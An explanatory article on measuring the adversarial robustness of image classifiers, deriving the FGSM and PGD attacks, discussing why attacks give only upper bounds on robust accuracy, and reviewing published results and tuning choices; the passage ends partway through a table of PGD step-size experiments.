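# Measuring the worst-case accuracy of image classifiers with FGSM and PGD attacks

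## What robust accuracy is and why an attack can only estimate it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly whatever small change an attacker makes to them. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers estimate it by running an attack algorithm against the model and counting the images it still labels correctly. The two best-known attack algorithms are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD).

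Most of the work uses three collections of images:

- MNIST holds 70,000 small grey-scale scans of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Logits, loss and gradient

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so its list $x$ has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. The network computes one raw score per class from this list. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the correct class $y$:

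$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L(x, y) = -\log p_y .$$

If a three-class model is given a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, the probability of cat is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If a slight change to the pixels then shifts the logits to 2.5, 3 and 0, the model predicts dog, the probability of cat falls to 0.37, and the loss rises to 1.00.

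Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, with little extra computation. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases slightly and the rest stay fixed. An attacker can use the list to decide whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss, at least for small changes, since the gradient may be quite different further from the original picture.

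### The discovery of 2013

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. Two groups published such attacks on neural networks in 2013, for different purposes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would give an image a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m ,$$

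where $f$ is the model's answer and $m$ the number of entries in the image. They called the exact solution hard to compute and settled for an approximate one from a general-purpose optimiser. It was good enough. For every network they studied, and for every image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable picture that the network got wrong, and they named these pictures adversarial examples.

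Their MNIST results show a weakness that ordinary testing had missed. One small network misclassified only 1.64% of test images, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about five times that size made it misclassify 5%. Nearly every image has misclassified inputs close to it, but random sampling around the image will hardly ever find one.

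Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached the subject from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; the online copy dates from 2017). They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, using a corpus of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The attacker could only add keywords to a file, up to a limit, and chose them by following the gradient of the detector's score. Linear support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust.

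The attack had often failed because a neural network's score can be almost flat far from its decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the search towards files resembling harmless ones, and the attack evaded the networks far more often. The detectors had not changed, but the improved attack gave a better estimate of how safe they were.

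### What the attacker may do

A measurement of this kind needs stated limits on what the attacker may do. If the attacker may repaint the whole picture, every classifier fails. If the limits are unstated, either no experiment can refute a claim of robustness or any experiment can. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, as part of the defence.

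In the standard image tests, the attacker tries to cause any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Evaluators prefer the white-box setting because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and the reverse doesn't hold. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, that the attacker knows the system.

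The capabilities come down to a limit on the size of the change $\delta$. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} .$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of changes. The inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image form a ball around it, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

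*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, moving each up or down independently.

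The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and it limits the combined change to all colour values rather than the change to each one. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly over the picture and move each value by little more than two of its 255 steps.

The budgets are small so that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball: a frog should still be a frog to anyone who looks. (Whether small balls are the right limit is disputed.)

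### Two accuracies

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model gives to image $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For $n$ test images with correct labels $y_i$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big].$$

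Because the second line takes a minimum over the ball, a single $\delta$ that causes a misclassification is enough to turn the image's 1 into a 0. The ball includes $\delta = 0$, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

"Worst case" here means the worst change to each image, and the outer sum still averages the results over images. According to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), a robust accuracy of 90% does not indicate which images are easiest to attack.

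An attack is a method of searching for the bad $\delta$. It can't climb the 0-or-1 count directly, because that count is flat nearly everywhere and has no useful gradient. So most attacks climb a loss instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y),$$

and they conceded that one can never be certain a given attack has found the most damaging example.

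### Why a failed attack proves nothing

If an attack finds a change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the model mislabel $x + \delta$, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by feeding $x + \delta$ to the model. If the attack finds nothing, the ball may contain no adversarial example, or it may contain many that the search missed because it got stuck, as it did on the flat regions of the PDF detectors. The failed run looks the same in both cases. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a note on a software library of attacks, describes this asymmetry.

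In the formula, an attack replaces the minimum over all of $\Delta$ with the value at one chosen point, and the value at one point can't be lower than the minimum. The accuracy that remains under attack is therefore always equal to the robust accuracy or above it. In the version given by *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), if an attack succeeds on a fraction $E$ of the inputs, at most $1 - E$ of them can be robust. Every attack yields an upper bound. (Lower bounds need a proof for each image, which is a different technique.)

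A weak attack makes a model's robust accuracy look higher than it is, and adding test images doesn't reduce this error. Clean accuracy measured on 10,000 test images also has an error, since another 10,000 images would give a slightly different figure, but that error can go in either direction and shrinks as the test set grows. If the true accuracy is near 50%, it is typically about half a percentage point. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) points out that a high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

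Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an adversary who searches deliberately may find it.

### Why nobody computes the exact figure

Checking every allowed picture is infeasible. The ball of radius 8/255 around a single CIFAR-10 image holds roughly $10^{3780}$ pictures, because each of the 3,072 colour values can take 17 possible whole numbers.

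A cleverer method uses the structure of the network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged (the unit is "on") and turn negative ones into zero (the unit is "off"). If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and checking whether an ℓ∞ ball contains a wrong answer becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the method may have to check every on-off pattern, and a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ of them, about $10^{90}$.

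Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every network, and none can exist unless P = NP. Their algorithm guesses whether a ReLU unit is on or off only when necessary, and with it they proved properties of aircraft-advisory networks with 300 ReLU units each. By comparison, a single 16-channel convolutional layer at CIFAR-10's full 32×32 resolution has 16,384 ReLU units.

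The original proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired them and found that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds on that result and shows that the corresponding problem of deciding whether a ReLU network's outputs stay within set limits for all allowed inputs is co-NP-complete.

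Approximating the answer is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest successful change within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true value, where $n$ is the number of units. The size of a change here is the sum of its entries' absolute values.

These are theorems about the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be kinder. Still, they explain why the field lives with attacks.

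### Several attacks on the same images

Because each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, it makes sense to run more than one, but combining the results takes some care. Suppose a model classifies images 1 to 9 of a ten-image test set correctly and image 10 incorrectly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 3, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 5.

| Images | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
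|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 and 5 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 to 9 | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

The model classifies six images correctly under each attack, so the average and the minimum of the two accuracies are both 60%. But it misclassifies each of images 1 to 5 under at least one of the attacks, so at most four images can be robust, and the upper bound on robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy may be even lower, since a third attack might make the model misclassify image 6.

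The right procedure is to take the worst result for each image and then average over the images. Goodfellow calls this attack bundling and shows how far off the result can be when the averaging comes first. If each of 100 attacks fools a model on a different one of 100 images that it otherwise gets right, each attack alone gives 99% accuracy, but the bundled accuracy is zero. The overlap in the table is realistic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, argue for combining attacks partly because two attacks may give similar accuracy on one model while succeeding on different images.

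Bundling assumes that the attacker can try every attack before choosing one picture. An attacker with a private copy of the model can do that, though Goodfellow acknowledges that one with only a second to act can't. The assumption is natural for a worst-case figure in the white-box setting.

Averaging over attacks has no comparable justification. If we add to the example a weak attack C that causes no new errors and so leaves accuracy at 90%, the average rises from 60% to 70% even though the model has not changed. This mistake appears in published work. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average result, and a method called NAT came first on CIFAR-10. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected that NAT had already proved less accurate under earlier attacks than the method of Mądry and colleagues, for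 every measure of distortion.

DEEPSEC also averaged across threat models. Carlini explained that a score of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a threat model at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45%, and a limit on the number of changed entries with 5%) and then picking one of the available attacks at random. A real attacker would not choose threat models and attacks at random.

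## The Fast Gradient Sign Method (2014–2015)

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples in 2013 by running a slow optimisation for every image. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which computes the gradient only once per image and so takes about as much computation as one training step on that image. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses FGSM as its main gradient-based robustness test and calls it the most widely used attack in the literature.

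### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L(x+\delta, y)$ the most while moving no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss of a neural network is a complicated function, so FGSM replaces it with its linear approximation at the original image. Writing $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ for the gradient there,

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

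The first term doesn't depend on $\delta$, so only the sum matters. Under an ℓ∞ limit each $\delta_i$ may take any value from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, whatever the other entries do, and the attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and the solution is

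$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{with a predicted rise in loss of } \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

The step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny effect on the loss moves as far as one with a large effect. Each pixel has its own limit, and moving one pixel less would not allow another to move more.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, set out this derivation and applied it to other norms. With an ℓ2 limit the entries share one budget, and the best use of it is to move along the gradient itself:

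$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{with a predicted rise of } \varepsilon \|g\|_2 .$$

If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the attack applies all the allowed change to the entry with the largest gradient. Shaham and colleagues used this method to make an MNIST network misread digits by altering a single pixel.

The result must also be a valid image, so an evaluator clips any value below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit:

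$$x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))\big).$$

Clipping still gives an optimal solution to the linearised ℓ∞ problem, because it only shortens the interval of allowed values for some pixels, and the best value is still at an end of that interval. In the ℓ2 version, clipping can leave unused some of the perturbation budget that other pixels could have used.

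A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label $t$ instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

$$x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))\big).$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) explains why someone might want a targeted attack. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability produces more striking errors, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

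### A worked example

For example, suppose a classifier has four input features and a linear score $w \cdot x$, where $w = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2, -0.4)$. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input $(0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4)$ belongs to class A and scores 0.12, so it is classified correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from each feature with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to each feature with a negative weight.

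| Input | Weight | Original value | Value after FGSM | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| **Total** | | **score 0.12** | **score −0.02** | **−0.14** |

The score falls by 0.14 and the decision changes to class B. Random noise that moves each input up or down by 0.1 with equal probability leaves the score unchanged on average, because the effects tend to cancel. Of the 16 possible combinations of ups and downs, only the one that FGSM picks changes the decision.

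With four inputs, then, noise still has a one-in-sixteen chance of success. The gap widens quickly with more inputs. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, with an average weight size of 0.01, and the budget is 8/255. Each input can shift the score by only about 0.0003, but the attack lines up all the shifts in the same direction:

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

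If all the weights have that size, random changes of 8/255 up or down typically shift the score by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues had seen on MNIST, where much larger random noise did far less harm than their adversarial examples.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, which early guesses had attributed to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, an attacker can move its score by $\varepsilon m n$ without changing any input by more than $\varepsilon$. This shift grows with the number of inputs.

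Designers keep deep networks nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. For example, a ReLU unit is linear when its input is positive. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if networks are close enough to linear, an attack derived for a linear model should work on them too, and they took the success of FGSM as evidence that networks are that close to linear.

For logistic regression the attack involves no approximation at all. This model has two classes, which we can label $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and one score $s = w \cdot x + b$. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, which rises whenever $ys$ falls. So the change that lowers $ys$ the most also raises the loss the most, and since $s$ is linear, FGSM finds exactly that change. Clipping aside, the attack subtracts $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ from $ys$, and an image is robust precisely when

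$$y(w \cdot x + b) > \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

For a linear binary classifier, one FGSM step gives the exact robust accuracy rather than an upper bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

The guarantee does not hold even for a linear model with ten classes. The gradient combines the directions towards all nine wrong classes, but the best direction may be towards only one of them.

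### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a ten-class linear softmax classifier and two maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

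The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" defends it because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. The paper's CIFAR-10 budget isn't comparable with today's 8/255, because preprocessing had already changed the scale of the images it applies to.

The 89.4% error means that the MNIST maxout network's robust accuracy at this budget can't be above 10.6%.

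The speed of FGSM also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on an FGSM example made afresh from the current weights:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)),\, y\big).$$

Adversarial training reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead gave an error of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training also reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% for a network of the original size.

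Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, when the linear approximation holds, the combined loss equals the ordinary loss plus $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_i |g_i|$. This training therefore pushes down $\sum_i |g_i|$, which determines how much FGSM can increase the loss.

An error of 17.9% leaves an accuracy of 82.1% under FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the newly trained network on FGSM examples made for the original one, and its error was 19.6%. This attack did slightly better than the white-box attack, even though it used none of the trained network's own gradients. The network's robust accuracy was therefore at most 80.4%, so the white-box FGSM score overestimated it.

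### Disputes over the cause

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument from dimension considers only how the attacker's shift in the score grows with the number of inputs. The score itself also grows, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The larger images had about 51 times as many inputs, but the changes needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits looked no smaller.

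The objection holds if the score grows as fast as the attacker's shift. This happens when a digit is enlarged, because each pixel becomes a patch of similar pixels. If the weights have random signs, most of their contributions to the score cancel, but the attacker can still match each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, so the changes add up. In the CIFAR-10 example above, random signs and pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would give a score with a typical magnitude of about 0.3, which the attacker's shift of 0.96 would outweigh.

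Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a different correction. Networks with more inputs are normally given smaller starting weights, with a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker's shift grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. They proved this for a wide class of networks before training, and in their experiments the pattern persisted after training unless they regularised the networks strongly.

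Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that had 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by repainting the right half, which a person would notice. This refutes the claim that a linear classifier with many inputs always has adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts, in directions along which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

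Later theory supports a narrower version of the linear account. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one step along the gradient very probably flips the output of a two-layer network with random weights, provided the network isn't exponentially wide. The step is tiny compared with the length of the input, and the gradient hardly changes over such distances. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width and extended the result to networks with more layers. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. However, both results are for untrained networks, and Bubeck and colleagues noted that it was still hard to explain theoretically why some networks resist one step but are fooled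 by several.

The evidence for trained networks is mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) points to adversarial examples that violate local linearity, and to less linear classifiers that are no more robust.

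A newer candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that they could control the robustness of small models by changing how much superposition the models had. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that linearity lets gradient attacks work, but that the overlap determines which directions are sensitive. There is still no agreed explanation, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Linearity explains well why an attack that takes so little computation succeeds so often, but it is harder to explain why trained networks have such fragile directions.

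### When one step misleads

FGSM measures the slope at the original image and then jumps the full distance. If the loss bends on the way, the attack can jump past an adversarial example. Suppose that changing one pixel by $\delta$ gives the correct class a score of

$$s(\delta) = 0.12 - 6\delta + 60\delta^2 ,$$

and that the model is wrong when $s$ is negative. At $\delta = 0$ the slope is −6, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the linear approximation predicts a score of −0.48, but the actual score is 0.12, exactly where it started. The attack fails, even though at $\delta = 0.05$ the score is −0.03 and the model is wrong. With the smaller budget $\varepsilon = 0.05$, FGSM would have succeeded.

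True robust accuracy can't rise when the budget grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, but accuracy measured with a one-step attack can. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with a single step towards the least likely class. Its accuracy was 27.2% at a budget of 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. The weak attack therefore overstated robust accuracy at 16/255 by at least 2.3 percentage points. Ordinary FGSM showed a similar limit, with an error between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

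A single step works even less well for targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner aimed at randomly chosen labels and let $\varepsilon$ grow as large as necessary. One step still reached the chosen label for only 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, whereas repeated small steps reached it for at least 99% on all three. They remarked that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

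When the perturbation budget is small enough, the loss is often close to linear across the allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then produces examples close to those of Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. FGSM is less reliable with larger budgets and on defended models, some of which learn to resist only FGSM. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues defended kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but 45.8% under PGD with 20 smaller steps.

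Shaham and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples and plotted their accuracy under FGSM as the budget grew. Mądry and colleagues' most telling example is a result they cite from this work, 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No second attack algorithm is needed to show that this figure is too high. Every value on that scale lies within 0.5 of middle grey, so an attacker with this budget could turn every test image into the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier must give identical pictures the same label. With ten classes of about equal size, that label is right for about one image in ten, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 10%.

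FGSM cannot produce the grey picture. At $\varepsilon = 0.7$, it either moves a black pixel to 0.7 or, after clipping, leaves it at 0, so the pixel never ends up at 0.5.

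## Projected Gradient Descent (2016–2017)

An attacker can avoid overshooting by taking a short step, computing the gradient again at the new picture, and repeating. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this repeated form of FGSM in 2016, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and called it the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image, $x^0 = x$, and repeats the update

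$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping keeps every colour value valid and within $\varepsilon$ of its original. Kurakin and his co-authors moved each value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step. For a budget $\varepsilon$ on the same scale they took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which comes to 10 steps for $\varepsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\varepsilon = 16$. That was enough to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation affordable.

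Repeating the gradient step helped most when the attack aimed at the least likely class. At a budget of 8/255, an ordinary ImageNet network kept 27.2% accuracy after a single step towards that class. Kurakin and colleagues reduced this to 1.8% by repeating the step. Repeating the untargeted step left accuracy at 26.4%, at least 24.6 percentage points above the network's robust accuracy.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues centred their work on the repeated attack, which they called Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). Carlini and colleagues describe PGD as nearly identical to the earlier version, except that it starts at a random point. The name comes from optimisation, where projecting a point means moving it to the nearest allowed one. The attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

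### The algorithm

An evaluator chooses a budget $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $T$ and a number of runs $R$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, PGD under an ℓ∞ limit then works as follows:

1. **Random start.** Add to each colour value a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. Call this picture $x^0$.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture $x^t$ and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $u = x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))$.
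3. **Projection onto the ball.** If an entry $u_i$ lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the original $x_i$, move it back to $x_i - \varepsilon$ or $x_i + \varepsilon$, whichever is nearer.
4. **Clipping to valid pixels.** Replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The result is $x^{t+1}$.
5. **Check.** If the model mislabels $x^{t+1}$, stop and count the image as lost.
6. **Repetition.** Otherwise return to step 2, until the run has taken $T$ steps.
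7. **Restart.** If the run fails, begin again at step 1 with a new random start, up to $R$ runs in all.

An image counts towards the accuracy under attack if the model still classifies it correctly after every run of the attack. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack count as errors.

Suppose the budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale. If the steps have pushed a colour value from 120 to 129, the projection returns it to 128. If they have pushed another from 3 to −2, the projection does not change it, but the clipping raises it to 0.

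For an ℓ2 limit, the attack moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient itself. If the whole change $\delta$ is then longer than $\varepsilon$, the attack projects by shrinking it to length $\varepsilon$. Clipping the pixel values afterwards can't push the picture out of the ball, since it only brings them closer to their original values.

Without the random start, every run would follow the same path and restarts would be useless. In a single-step attack, a random start can make the attack stronger or weaker. Mądry and colleagues tried FGSM with a small random move beforehand on two large CIFAR-10 networks. Compared with plain FGSM, this lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1% on the ordinarily trained network, but raised it from 56.1% to 60.3% on the network they had trained against PGD.

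### A case where FGSM fails and PGD succeeds

Define the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. A negative margin means an error. Suppose an attacker can change a single number $\delta$, with a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, and the margin is

$$m(\delta) = 0.2 - \delta + \delta^2, \qquad \text{with slope} \qquad m'(\delta) = -1 + 2\delta .$$

At $\delta = 0$ the slope is −1, so both attacks increase $\delta$ to lower the margin. FGSM uses its whole budget in one step. PGD takes steps of 0.25, here without a random start to make the comparison easier.

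| Attack | δ before the step | Slope there | δ after the step | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The model is wrong for every $\delta$ between about 0.28 and 0.72. FGSM steps past this interval and ends with the same margin it started with, while PGD finds an error at its second step.

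PGD can also fail here if its step size is too large, or too small for the number of steps. With a step size of 1, it moves to $\delta = 1$, where the slope has the opposite sign, then back to 0, and keeps alternating between these two points. With a step size of 0.01, 20 steps only reach $\delta = 0.2$, where the margin is still 0.04, and the first error comes at step 28.

The algorithm checks the model's answer after every step because a later step can undo a successful attack. With a step size of 0.4, the first step reaches $\delta = 0.4$, where the margin is −0.04 and the model is wrong. If the attack continued, it would alternate between 0.8, where the margin is 0.04 and the model is right, and 0.4. An evaluator who ran 20 steps and checked only the last picture would record a failed attack.

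### Step size, steps and restarts

A colour value that starts at one end of its allowed interval may need to move $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other end, so a run with step size $\alpha$ needs at least $2\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps to reach every point of the ball. Many runs need far more because the gradient changes direction on the way. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check whether the attack succeeds more often. For $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and a step size of 1/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 1,000 steps, though they cite cases that took a million.

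There is no formula for the best step size. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares sizes from $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/75$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 150 steps and the best of 10 random starts. On average, $\varepsilon/10$ worked best for ℓ∞ attacks, while $\varepsilon/4$ was best or close to it for ℓ2. But Croce and Hein showed in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* that the best choice differs between classifiers, which led them to an attack that sets its own step size.

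*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) records in unusual detail how researchers tuned PGD against one CIFAR-10 model, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the accuracies below are for five restarts.

| Steps | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

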